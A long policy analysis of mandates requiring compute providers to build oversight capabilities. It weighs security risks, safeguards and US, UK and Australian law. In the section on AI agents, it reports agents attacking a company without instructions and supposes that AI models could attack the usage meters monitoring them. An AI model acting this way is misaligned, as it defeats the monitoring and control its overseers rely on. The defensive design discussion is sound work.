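The best-known statement of the security argument is *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by 15 computer scientists and security experts, including Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze and Susan Landau. The paper argues that guaranteeing the government access to encrypted data would require companies to give up good practices, such as deleting encryption keys after use. It also argues that such access would make systems more complex, and so more likely to contain flaws, and that whoever held the keys would become a target.

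Bellovin, Blaze and Landau had also opposed extending CALEA-style mandates to internet services. With Sandy Clark, they argued in 2013 that investigators should instead use flaws that already exist in suspects' devices. This approach puts fewer bystanders at risk than building new access into everyone's service, though it wouldn't work for routine compute oversight.

Defenders of mandates reply that most lawful wiretaps run without known compromise, and that poor general security was to blame for Salt Typhoon. The second point has good support. The FCC found that the hackers exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and many of the systems they entered lacked proper activity logs.

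The lack of known compromises is weaker evidence of security, because successful intruders try to leave no trace. A failed text message exposed the Greek taps, which might otherwise have gone on much longer.

Poor security helps explain how the hackers got in, but what they could get once inside depended partly on the wiretap systems, so blaming general security doesn't fully answer the researchers either. If large phone companies left known flaws unfixed for years, legislators should expect some compute providers to do the same, and should limit how much damage an intruder could do.

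### What an attacker could gain from compute oversight

The danger varies a great deal from one compute capability to another.

| Capability | What an attacker could gain | Would the customer notice? |
|---|---|---|
| KYC checks and usage totals | Owners' names and evidence of secret projects | Probably not |
| Cluster register and chip locations | Addresses of the largest data centers | No |
| Workload readings | When a developer is training, and when it changes its methods | Probably not |
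| Access to contents | Training data, code and model weights | Probably not |
| Power to halt a job | The ability to sabotage a customer or demand a ransom | Yes, immediately |
| On-chip licenses | The ability to stop many clusters or unlock restricted chips | Only if the chips stopped |

Providers already hold most customer records, so requiring them to keep those records adds little risk. Pooling them adds more. Suppose 20 providers each hold a twentieth of the records and each has a 2 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent,

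chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − 0.02)^20 ≈ 33%

Each breach would expose only 5 percent of the records, so the average yearly exposure is 2 percent. Adding a clearinghouse with the same 2 percent yearly risk of a breach would raise the average to about 4 percent, because the providers would still have their own copies. A single breach of the clearinghouse would also expose all the records. Verified ownership data would make these records especially revealing, because it could link a secret project to a company that had rented chips through subsidiaries.

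Model weights are the most serious loss, because nobody can take back a stolen copy. The weights of the 400-billion-parameter model described earlier take up 800 gigabytes.

time to copy the model = size of the model ÷ speed of the connection

An inspector's connection that carried 10 gigabits per second could copy an 800-gigabyte AI model in about 11 minutes. At 1,000 bytes an hour, which is enough for a meter that reports a few numbers, copying the model would take more than 90,000 years. This limit wouldn't protect small secrets, however, because a 32-byte encryption key would fit in a single report.

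Unlike a wiretap, an unlawful halt would be obvious to the customer, so an attacker couldn't secretly use the power for months. But even one halt can be expensive, and an attacker who controlled on-chip licensing might be able to stop many companies' clusters at once.

An attacker might also want to change the records instead of stealing them. A developer hiding a training run would gain more from a meter that reported too little than from a rival's usage data. The Greek intruders similarly hid their taps from Vodafone's staff.

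### Attackers that run on the metered chips

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, make these risks more urgent. In 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions to do so. METR has also found that models' ability to complete long software tasks is growing quickly. It did not measure hacking directly, but breaking into a computer network is largely software work, so a security plan based on today's models could be out of date within a year.

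A capable AI model might attack the meter on the machine where it runs, whether or not its developer wanted it to. CALEA never had this problem, because a telephone call can't attack the switch that carries it. To reduce this risk, the meter should run on separate hardware that the customer's software can't reach, and providers should test it against capable AI agents before relying on it.

Agents could also help defenders by searching a provider's systems for flaws and reviewing logs that people don't have time to read. This would be most useful against known flaws like those the FCC described, provided the provider fixed what the agents found.

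### Safeguards for compute capabilities

The most reliable safeguard is to leave out unnecessary capabilities. If a regulator needs only usage totals, the provider shouldn't build a way to read customers' models. Providers can also keep some capabilities disconnected until they need them. For example, the controls for an emergency halt don't have to be reachable from the internet, although a usage meter has to run constantly.

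Split control means that no single person or organization can use a capability alone. A halt command might need digital signatures from two of three parties, such as the provider, the regulator and a court officer. Suppose each party has a 5 percent chance of losing its signing key to an attacker in a given year, and a 5 percent chance of being unreachable in an emergency.

| Signatures required | Chance an attacker can issue a halt | Chance nobody can issue a lawful halt |
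|---|---|---|
| One party's | 5% | 5% |
| Both of two parties' | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three parties' | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The figures are illustrative and assume that the failures are independent. If all three parties used the same signing software, one flaw could compromise them all. The machines also have to check the signatures themselves. Requiring an employee to approve each command doesn't stop an intruder who sends commands directly to the equipment, much as the Greek intruders bypassed the management program.

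Tamper-evident logs make it hard to alter a record unnoticed. Each entry includes a hash of the one before:

new hash = hash of (new entry + previous hash)

If someone changes an old entry, every later hash stops matching. An intruder who controlled the whole log could recalculate the later hashes, so the provider should regularly send the latest hash to an outside body, which could then detect a change without seeing customer data. But this method can't show that an entry was true when it was recorded, so it wouldn't catch a compromised meter that logged false readings from the start.

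Logs also have to be kept for longer than an intrusion is likely to stay hidden. The Greek taps ran for about seven months, while the switches kept their logs for five days. A compute provider could reasonably keep records of every release of data and every halt for several years, since those records would take up little space. But keeping detailed workload readings for longer would give an intruder more to steal.

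The National Security Agency's December 2026 announcement about AI companies' discoveries suggests that the cryptography behind signatures and logs may also need replacing. A law should therefore require providers to be able to change their cryptographic methods, rather than permanently specify one. Keys and signature methods built into chips are the hardest to change.

Outside auditors could compare the halts and data releases that officials authorized with those that happened. An auditor could have done the same with Vodafone's taps if the company had bought the management program. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend regular audits and a separate monitoring computer that intruders can't alter from the main system. They also suggest using aviation as a model, since national and international agencies closely monitor airlines and aircraft makers. Certification is optional under the Warner-Cruz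 bill, but a compute law should require audits because the government would be creating part of the risk.

The same auditors should inspect the regulator and any clearinghouse, since the 2026 breach at the FBI involved the government's own system. The clearinghouse should also delete records it no longer needs. An FBI official said in February 2026 that Salt Typhoon was probably keeping its stolen data "in perpetuity," so deleting records helps only if it is done before a breach.

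A compute law should also specify what providers must do immediately after discovering an intrusion. They should have to preserve evidence and notify a designated authority before removing the intruder's software, unless waiting would cause serious harm. Prevelakis and Spinellis warn that punishing companies can encourage them to hide break-ins. A sensible rule would impose smaller penalties on providers that report promptly and reserve the largest for those that conceal a breach or ignore known flaws.

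## US legal authority to impose capability duties on compute providers

No existing US law clearly lets an agency require compute providers to build meters, classifiers or halt controls. Four statutes, including CALEA, cover parts of such a requirement, and since 2021 the government has used the other three on AI or cloud companies.

| Law | Most useful power | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| CALEA (1994) | Makes covered companies build capabilities | Excludes information services |
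| Defense Production Act (1950) | Makes companies keep records and file reports | Doesn't clearly cover new measuring tools |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Regulates or blocks foreign transactions and requires records of them | Needs a declared emergency and a foreign interest |
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Requires licenses and attaches conditions to them | Mostly misses chips and customers inside the United States |

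CALEA is the only one of the four authorities that Congress wrote to make companies build equipment, but it excludes information services, so it does not cover rented GPU clusters.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to direct private industry toward military needs. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," require companies to keep records, and inspect their premises. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, has long used this power to survey defense suppliers.

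President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reporting in Executive Order 14110, his 2023 order on AI. Developers had to report their largest training runs, how they protected their models, and the results of safety tests. Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed collecting this information every quarter, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

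A future president could issue a similar order if the Act is in force at the time. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it every few years, so it is a poor basis for a permanent duty.

The government could probably use Section 705 of the Defense Production Act to make a provider report its chip-hours and keep the records in a standard form. A duty to keep records probably doesn't extend to installing power sensors or developing a classifier. The information also has to help the government carry out the Act, for example by showing whether American industry can support national defense. A census of large clusters fits that purpose much better than constant monitoring of customers.

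Another part of the Act lets the government install its own equipment in private plants. Congress meant this to expand production, so a court would probably not accept it as authority to install a meter.

### Emergency powers and the cloud rule

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) applies once the president declares a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The president can then regulate or block transactions in which a foreign person has an interest, and require anyone to keep full records of them.

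Executive Order 13984, issued in January 2021 to address foreign misuse of American cloud services, relied on IEEPA. It directed the Commerce Department to require infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify their foreign customers, and authorized the department to restrict accounts linked to cyberattacks. The department's January 2024 proposal combined these identity checks with the 2023 order's duty to report foreign training runs.

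That proposal doesn't appear to have become a final rule. Trump's revocation of the 2023 order removed the basis for its reporting requirements, but the 2021 order, which he signed in his first term, still supports the identity checks. In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a bill to let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill would be less necessary if reporting were already compulsory.

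The text of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) supports record-keeping requirements well. It is a weaker basis for a general capability mandate because it doesn't cover an American developer renting chips from an American cloud provider with no foreign interest involved. A rule about foreign customers could still require a system that covers every customer, because a provider would have to check them all to find out which were foreign. But the government couldn't use IEEPA to demand usage reports on purely domestic customers.

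The Act also protects the exchange of "informational materials," such as publications and films. In 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly for this reason. A foreign customer could argue that a dataset or a published model deserves the same protection. That argument wouldn't help much against a rule based only on chip-hours.

### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a license before anyone ships a sensitive item abroad, transfers it from one foreign country to another, or changes its user or purpose within a foreign country. BIS can refuse the license or attach conditions, which gives it a way to get companies to build oversight capabilities that it couldn't directly order them to build.

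BIS has done this several times with AI chips. In October 2024, its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created a program that offers preapproved foreign data centers quicker access to chips. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* set conditions for selling some advanced chips to China. The recipient must use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

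US export controls had a large gap for rented computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that its rules didn't cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

BIS narrowed the gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A company now needs a license to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also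 covers data center customers whose ultimate parent company is based in one of these places.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that accounts for numerical precision:

total processing performance ≈ trillions of operations per second × bits per number

A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 such chips. They would take over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations at 40 percent of their peak speed. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train the largest models.

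Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that operators must add up computing power across linked data centers. A later change of use can also trigger the license requirement, even if the operator wasn't involved in the original export. To comply, an operator must know who ultimately owns each large customer and how much computing power such customers have in total. This comes close to a capability mandate for KYC checks and usage meters, although the rule doesn't require either by name.

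Data center operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." The threat works because they will want more chips, so it would have less effect on an operator that already had all it needed. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable."

The rule also formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan that BIS issued in January 2025 and stopped enforcing that May. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* lists both export-control law and IEEPA as its legal authorities.

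Even after these changes, export law leaves a large gap in domestic oversight. An American developer that trains a model in Virginia on chips that never leave the country usually needs no export license. A foreign company renting those chips also appears to fall outside the November rule, because Wiley describes the rule as covering foreign data centers.

### The June 2026 order and the action against Anthropic

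In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most powerful AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

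These events are good evidence that the government can stop some AI services quickly under existing law, but much weaker evidence that it can impose a general duty to build oversight capabilities. The action against Anthropic concerned two models from one developer and lasted less than three weeks. A cloud company deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on a meter would need to know what the meter must do and which other companies must install one.

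Informal pressure also leaves companies without CALEA's published requirements, safe harbor and cost relief. When a company cooperates because it fears an export order, its customers may never learn what it agreed to.

### Bills before Congress

The main bills would close gaps in export controls, and none would create a general capability mandate for compute providers.

| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
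|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department control foreign rivals' remote use of restricted chips | Passed the House in January, not among the bills set to join the defense package |
| Cloud Security Act | Let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily | Introduced in June |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the best chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access abroad | Set to join the defense package |
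| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips | Set to join the defense package |

Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). By December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act, the Chip Security Act and a bill on chipmaking equipment to the final defense bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not yet passed the final bill, but it has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

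Under the March version of the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Rehman objects that the department could choose "periodic" audits, which an operator might prepare for by moving chips before inspectors arrive. Surprise inspections would be harder to evade, but the bill's wording doesn't guarantee them.

The Cloud Security Act's duties are modest, but it would remove a real legal risk for domestic providers by creating a clear exception to the Stored Communications Act's limits on voluntarily disclosing customer records. A provider that didn't monitor its customers would still have little to report.

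### Stretching an old statute

In 2005 the FCC extended CALEA to broadband by reading ambiguous words in the statute broadly, and a court deferred to its reading. A court today would be much less likely to defer to an agency that tried this with compute.

The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). It held that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules, requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency's experience can still persuade them, and they respect its choices where Congress has clearly given it discretion. Congress gave the FCC the job of finding whether a service replaces local telephone service, but judges would now decide for themselves whether "switching or transmission" includes a data center's work.

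The Court also said it was not reopening earlier cases decided under the old doctrine, so *Loper Bright* did not overturn the broadband extension. In January 2025, however, the Sixth Circuit applied the new approach to a different telecommunications law, held that broadband is an information service, and struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules. The full Sixth Circuit has since agreed to rehear a decision that upheld the FCC's data-breach rules for carriers, according to Law360's *FCC Data Breach Reg Can't End-Run Congress, 6th Circ. Told*.

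The major-questions doctrine is a further obstacle. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. The doctrine probably wouldn't apply to a rule that made a dozen cloud companies connect their billing records to verified identities, but it probably would apply to a claim that a 1950 statute lets the president stop any large training run.

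In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports doesn't include imposing tariffs. Three of the six justices relied on the major-questions doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The ruling poses little threat to the identity checks in the 2021 order, because IEEPA explicitly mentions records, but treating "regulate" as permission to order new monitoring equipment is now riskier.

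Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented, has argued that the major-questions doctrine shouldn't apply to national security and foreign affairs. If more justices agreed, a president could defend a compute rule by tying it to foreign threats. That argument would help justify applying the rule to Chinese customers, but it would be less convincing for an American company training a model for Americans.

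Export controls are harder to challenge in court than other rules because Congress exempted them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the judicial review provisions that *Loper Bright* interpreted. Companies can still bring constitutional claims or argue that BIS plainly exceeded its authority. But an administration that wanted to avoid court would have good reason to use export law even where another statute fit better.

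### Compelled reports and compelled code

A new statute could provide the missing authority, but it would still have to satisfy the Constitution. The Fourth Amendment limits searches, and providers could also argue that a mandate violated their freedom of speech or took their property without compensation.

The First Amendment limits laws that force people to speak, not just censorship. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government has more freedom to require commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Lu concludes that a requirement to report a customer's name, payment details or computing use would probably meet this standard, because these are routine facts.

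Providers might object that such reports do little good, since customers can split their work or hide behind shell companies. Lu expects courts to defer to the government on this point, because the *Zauderer* test requires only a reasonable connection to a substantial interest.

The January 2024 cloud proposal's test of malicious capability is more vulnerable to legal challenge. Its examples of malicious activity included denial-of-service attacks and the generation of misinformation. Lu thinks a court might apply a stricter standard because a provider would have to judge what the model could do and what counted as malicious. Congress could avoid the problem by asking providers for measurements and leaving the judgments to the regulator.

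A duty to decrypt is more contentious. Since the 1990s, courts have treated some computer code as speech, including encryption software that academics wanted to publish. Lu argues that a provider's encryption expresses its views on privacy as well as protecting data. Forcing the provider to write a backdoor would make it contradict its promises to customers, and a backdoor affecting every account would be too broad to survive strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. An order about one phone in a criminal case might be easier to defend.

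The counterargument is that code is speech only when it communicates with people. A researcher who publishes an encryption program is explaining an idea to other researchers, while a program that decrypts files inside a data center, where no customer reads it, is mainly functional. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court held that code can be both expressive and functional, and it let the government regulate what the code did under a less demanding test.

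The functional argument is probably the better one for meters and halt controls. For three decades, CALEA has led manufacturers to write interception software, and no court has struck it down as compelled speech. Lu's point about broken promises would also count against almost any new safety rule, since such rules can make a company change a product it had advertised differently. The company can tell customers that the law has changed.

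Compelled decryption is a closer question under the First Amendment. A judge could reasonably find a required backdoor more expressive than a required usage meter, because the public debate over encryption is partly about political values. Copying CALEA's encryption exception would avoid the issue and leave duties that are much easier to defend.

### Uncompensated cost as a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. A provider could argue that an expensive mandate is a taking, but the argument would usually fail if it relied only on cost. Under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), courts consider the economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. Companies lose most such cases, even when a rule greatly reduces the value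 of their property.

Even the small cloud in the earlier example, which would spend about 14 percent of its revenue on compliance, would probably not win a takings case. Its claim would be stronger if the law made chips it had already bought unusable.

Physical installations are riskier for the government. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a law requiring a landlord to accept a cable company's equipment on a building was a taking, even though the equipment was small. The Court suggested that the result might differ if the landlord owned the equipment. A compute law would therefore be safer from a takings challenge if providers bought and owned their meters than if the regulator attached its own sensors to their power cables.

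Information can also be property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe a pesticide maker compensation for disclosing trade secrets it had promised to protect. A regulator that promised confidentiality and then published a developer's usage totals could face a similar claim. Strict limits on disclosure would reduce both the legal risk and the commercial harm.

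The usual remedy for a taking is money, so a compute provider that won a takings claim might still have to keep a required meter, with the government paying for it. Congress can also pay more than the Constitution requires, as it did in CALEA when it offered to fund upgrades to carriers' older equipment.

### What a new statute would have to specify

Congress doesn't have to design the equipment, but it should settle the questions most likely to end up in court.

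| Question | What the statute should state | Problem if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The minimum cluster size, the control test and any exclusions they override | A repeat of the broadband lawsuit |
| Capabilities | Each function providers must support, and features nobody may require | An agency could add a major new duty without clear authority |
| Updates | Who may change the thresholds, within what limits and for what reasons | Rules become outdated, or courts reject the changes |
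| Reports | The exact contents, with an exception to the Stored Communications Act | Providers can't lawfully send routine customer records |
| Stronger access | The legal process for workload readings, contents and halts | A routine inspection power could expand into a search or a shutdown |
| Cost | Which upgrades the government pays for, and what happens if it doesn't | Large clusters stay exempt, or providers sue |
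| Foreign subsidiaries | Whether the duty applies to them | Courts generally presume that US laws apply only at home |
| Enforcement | Required tests, deadlines, fines and appeals | Providers can have equipment that doesn't work |

A regulator's power to update the rules is the hardest part of the law to draft. Congress can't predict every change in AI, but an unlimited power would invite a constitutional challenge. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a broad grant of power to the FCC because Congress had given the agency enough guidance on how to use it. A compute law could similarly let a regulator move the reporting threshold between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations, based on published evidence about what models of that size can do. Adding a power to read customers' data should require another vote in Congress.

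### Whether states could act

States don't need a specific grant of power from Congress to regulate businesses, so a state legislature could pass its own compute mandate. California's legislature passed one in 2024, SB 1047, which would have required compute providers to check the identity of certain customers and to be able to shut down their computing. The governor vetoed the bill, so no court ruled on it.

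A state law that treated in-state and out-of-state companies alike would have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of those pigs. A state would have a much weaker case if it set its own policy toward Chinese customers, because the federal government is mainly responsible for foreign affairs.

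The Stored Communications Act is a more immediate problem because it restricts giving customer records to the government, including state agencies. A state law requiring cloud companies to report every large customer's total usage would probably conflict with the Act unless the customers consented. A state could more safely require companies to measure usage and keep the records, which it could then obtain by subpoena or court order when needed. This would quite closely follow CALEA, which separates the duty to build a capability from the legal authority to use it.

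Congress could also pass a law that blocks state action. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, but the prospect of a federal lawsuit could discourage a legislature from passing one.

The simplest way for a customer to avoid a state mandate would be to use data centers in another state. A law covering only data centers in California would not cover a training run in Texas, even if the developer was in San Francisco. States with many data centers have more influence. Virginia, for example, exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on their equipment and could make a working meter a condition of the exemption. Operators could decline the exemption, but the tax on a cluster that costs billions of dollars would usually be far more than the cost of the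 meter.

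## Capability notices to individual companies in the UK and Australia

CALEA imposes the same public duty on every company in a class. Britain and Australia can instead order one company at a time to build a capability, after consulting it and usually in secret. Both countries call the order a technical capability notice. As under CALEA, the company must build the capability before anyone has a warrant to use it.

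### Who can receive a British notice

Section 253 of the UK's *Investigatory Powers Act* (2016) lets the Secretary of State, in practice the Home Secretary, give a capability notice to a telecommunications operator, a postal operator, or a company that plans to become either. Only companies that receive a notice can be required to build capabilities under this section.

According to the government's *Notices regime code of practice* (2025), "telecommunications operator" covers not only phone companies but also providers of web-based email, messaging apps and cloud-based services, and can include a hotel that offers Wi-Fi. A company outside Britain can also qualify if it serves people there.

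The minister can only choose from a list of duties that Parliament has approved, set out in *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* (2018). For example, a notice can require an operator to be able to carry out an interception within one working day of receiving a warrant, and to intercept up to one in 10,000 of a service's British users at once, which is 2,000 people for a service with 20 million British users.

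Companies that serve 10,000 people or fewer are exempt from the duties to support interception and "equipment interference" (hacking). A notice can still require them to be able to supply communications data, such as who contacted whom and when.

### How the government gives a notice

1. Officials consult the company, usually long before any decision, about cost, feasibility and the design of the capability.

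2. The minister decides whether the notice is necessary to make sure the company can help with warrants and other authorizations under the Act, and whether the required work is proportionate to that aim. The minister must consider the likely benefits, the number of users, technical feasibility, cost and any other effects on the company.

3. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, reviews both conclusions. If the commissioner refuses approval, the minister can ask the chief commissioner, whose refusal is final.

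4. The company receives the notice, with a deadline for each step. It can send the notice back to the minister for review and doesn't have to comply with the disputed parts in the meantime. A technical board considers feasibility and cost, and a commissioner considers proportionality. The review must finish within 180 days unless the minister, a commissioner and the company agree to extend it.

CALEA has no equivalent to the third step, because Congress decided once, for all carriers, that the capability was worth having. But the British judge does not make the decision afresh and instead applies judicial review principles, which focus on whether the minister's decision was lawful and reasonable. The Act gives the company no right to address the judge at that stage, though it can present evidence during a later review.

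The government must also contribute to the company's costs. Under *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* of the Act, the contribution "must never be nil," but the minister decides its size. A company that expands its network for commercial reasons may itself have to pay to extend the capability.

A company needs the minister's permission to reveal that it has a notice. The code of practice explains that criminals who learned of a notice might switch to another company. This argument is reasonable for hiding a wiretap, but weaker for hiding a capability that most people would assume a large company has.

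### Encryption and the 2024 amendments

CALEA makes a carrier decrypt messages only if it supplied the encryption and has the key. A British notice can require a company to maintain the ability to remove encryption that it or someone acting on its behalf applied, where this is "reasonably practicable." The government still needs a warrant or other authorization to use that ability.

With confidential computing, CALEA's rule would exempt a cloud company that can't get the keys, but the British government could argue that the company applied the protection itself and should find a practicable way to remove it. The British duty wouldn't cover encryption that the customer added independently.

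Parliament amended the Act in 2024, with several changes to notices:

- While a notice is under review, the company may not make changes that would reduce its ability to help with warrants. It could previously go ahead with them.
- A notice expires after two years unless the government renews it with a commissioner's approval or adds further duties.
- The definition of an operator now covers a company that controls a system abroad which another company uses to serve people in Britain.
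- The minister can give a separate "notification notice" requiring a company to announce certain planned changes in advance.

A notification notice doesn't let the minister block the change. But a company that announces stronger encryption could then receive a capability notice. If it asked for a review, it would have to postpone the change for up to 180 days, or longer by agreement. CALEA gives the FBI no comparable way to delay a new service.

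### The notice to Apple

In January 2025, according to press reports, the British government gave Apple a notice about encrypted data in iCloud, the company's online storage service. Apple ordinarily holds the keys to most iCloud data and can decrypt it in response to a lawful demand. If a customer turns on an optional feature called Advanced Data Protection, the customer's own devices hold the keys to backups, photos and many other files, so Apple can't read those files.

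The *Washington Post* reported the notice in February 2025, and Apple withdrew the feature from British customers the same month. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple appears to have effectively complied by doing this. But nobody has published the notice, so it is unclear whether the withdrawal satisfied all of it. According to court papers described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the notice also covered interception and several categories of iCloud data.

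American officials objected to the demand. President Trump compared it to something one hears about in China, and Tulsi Gabbard ordered a legal review. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But the *Financial Times* reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. Privacy International, a campaign group, believed the new order applied only to British users.

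Apple took its challenge to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears surveillance cases. The Home Office wanted even the case's existence kept secret, but in April 2025 the tribunal disclosed that Apple had brought it. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* explains that the group and three co-claimants had filed their own complaint in March. The tribunal later dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple began a second in July 2026.

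The government still refused to confirm that a notice existed. In February 2026, a decision by Britain's information regulator, ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), upheld the Home Office's refusal to tell a member of the public whether it held information about one.

By September, Apple needed British permission to discuss the case with American officials. The tribunal's three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), quote a letter from two members of Congress saying that Britain had let Apple brief the attorney general, the vice president and their staff, but not Congress. The judges heard part of the case in public, part without the campaign groups, and part without the groups or Apple. A lawyer appointed to assist the tribunal argued for the absent parties.

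On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a technical capability notice. The judges said "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*. The tribunal had inferred that the government authorized the briefings behind some of the press reports, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). It kept the notice's contents secret and did not decide whether the notice was lawful. The parties expect a hearing on its lawfulness in the first half of 2027.

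Apple argues that the government can't use the Act to regulate the security features a company offers, and that the notice interferes with human rights more than necessary. A government spokesperson replied that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its existing ability to help investigators. Apple has that ability for ordinary iCloud accounts, but for accounts with Advanced Data Protection it would have to create it by getting the keys back.

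As of November 21, 2026, new British users still couldn't turn the feature on, and Apple had set no deadline for existing users, who will eventually have to turn it off. The case shows that an order to one company can affect millions of people who had no chance to comment on it. The government's secrecy lasted almost two years, and the legal question is still open.

### Australia's request and two notices

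Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 distinguishes between asking a company for help, requiring it to use capabilities it already has, and requiring it to build new ones.

| Power | Who gives it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance request | The head of an intelligence or law enforcement agency | Asks for voluntary help, which can include building something |
| Technical assistance notice | The head of the domestic intelligence agency or a law enforcement agency | Compels help that the company can already give |
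| Technical capability notice | The attorney-general, with the communications minister's approval | Compels the company to build a new capability |

Only the technical capability notice can require a company to build a new capability. The technical assistance notice is closer to the court order that made the New York Telephone Company lend the FBI its spare lines.

Both notices must be reasonable, proportionate, practicable and technically feasible. The attorney-general must normally consult the company for at least 28 days before giving a capability notice. The company can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge, but no judge has to approve the notice. Agencies still need a warrant for anything that required one before, such as reading a suspect's messages.

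Australia's cost rule is more generous to companies than Britain's. A company ordinarily recovers its reasonable costs of complying but makes no profit, unless it agrees to other terms with the government or the government finds that payment would be against the public interest.

### The ban on systemic weaknesses

Australian agencies can't make a company build a "systemic weakness" into encryption or another form of electronic protection, or stop it from fixing one. The Act defines a systemic weakness as one that affects "a whole class of technology." The definition excludes a weakness introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person, but agencies still can't require a selective weakness that would endanger other people's secure information.

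An order to weaken the encryption on every phone of one model would seem to violate the ban, while an order to send altered software to one suspect's phone might not. Critics object that a company that can alter the software for one phone can usually do so for millions. If a thief stole the altered software or the key that authorizes it, a weakness meant for one phone could affect many. Defenders reply that companies already protect the keys that authorize ordinary updates. The disagreement is partly technical, but the Act worsens it by not defining a "class of technology."

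For compute, the ban would distinguish fairly well between meters and access to contents. It wouldn't cover a meter that uses rental records, because the meter doesn't weaken any electronic protection, but it would almost certainly cover a hidden way into every confidential machine that uses a certain chip. Attestation is harder to classify because a flaw in the measuring program could expose a customer's data. A compute law could borrow the Australian ban, but it should list the protections it covers and require an independent security test before anyone installs a measuring program.

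### Reviews and use of the Australian powers

In 2020 James Renwick, then Australia's independent monitor of national security laws, recommended that an independent body headed by a retired judge approve both kinds of compulsory notice. He also wanted a clearer definition of systemic weakness. In December 2021 a parliamentary committee supported keeping the powers but recommended changing how they are overseen.

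The government's annual reports give the number of times law enforcement agencies used each power. These are the figures for the first two reporting periods:

| Period | Requests | Assistance notices | Capability notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 to June 2019 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| July 2019 to June 2020 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

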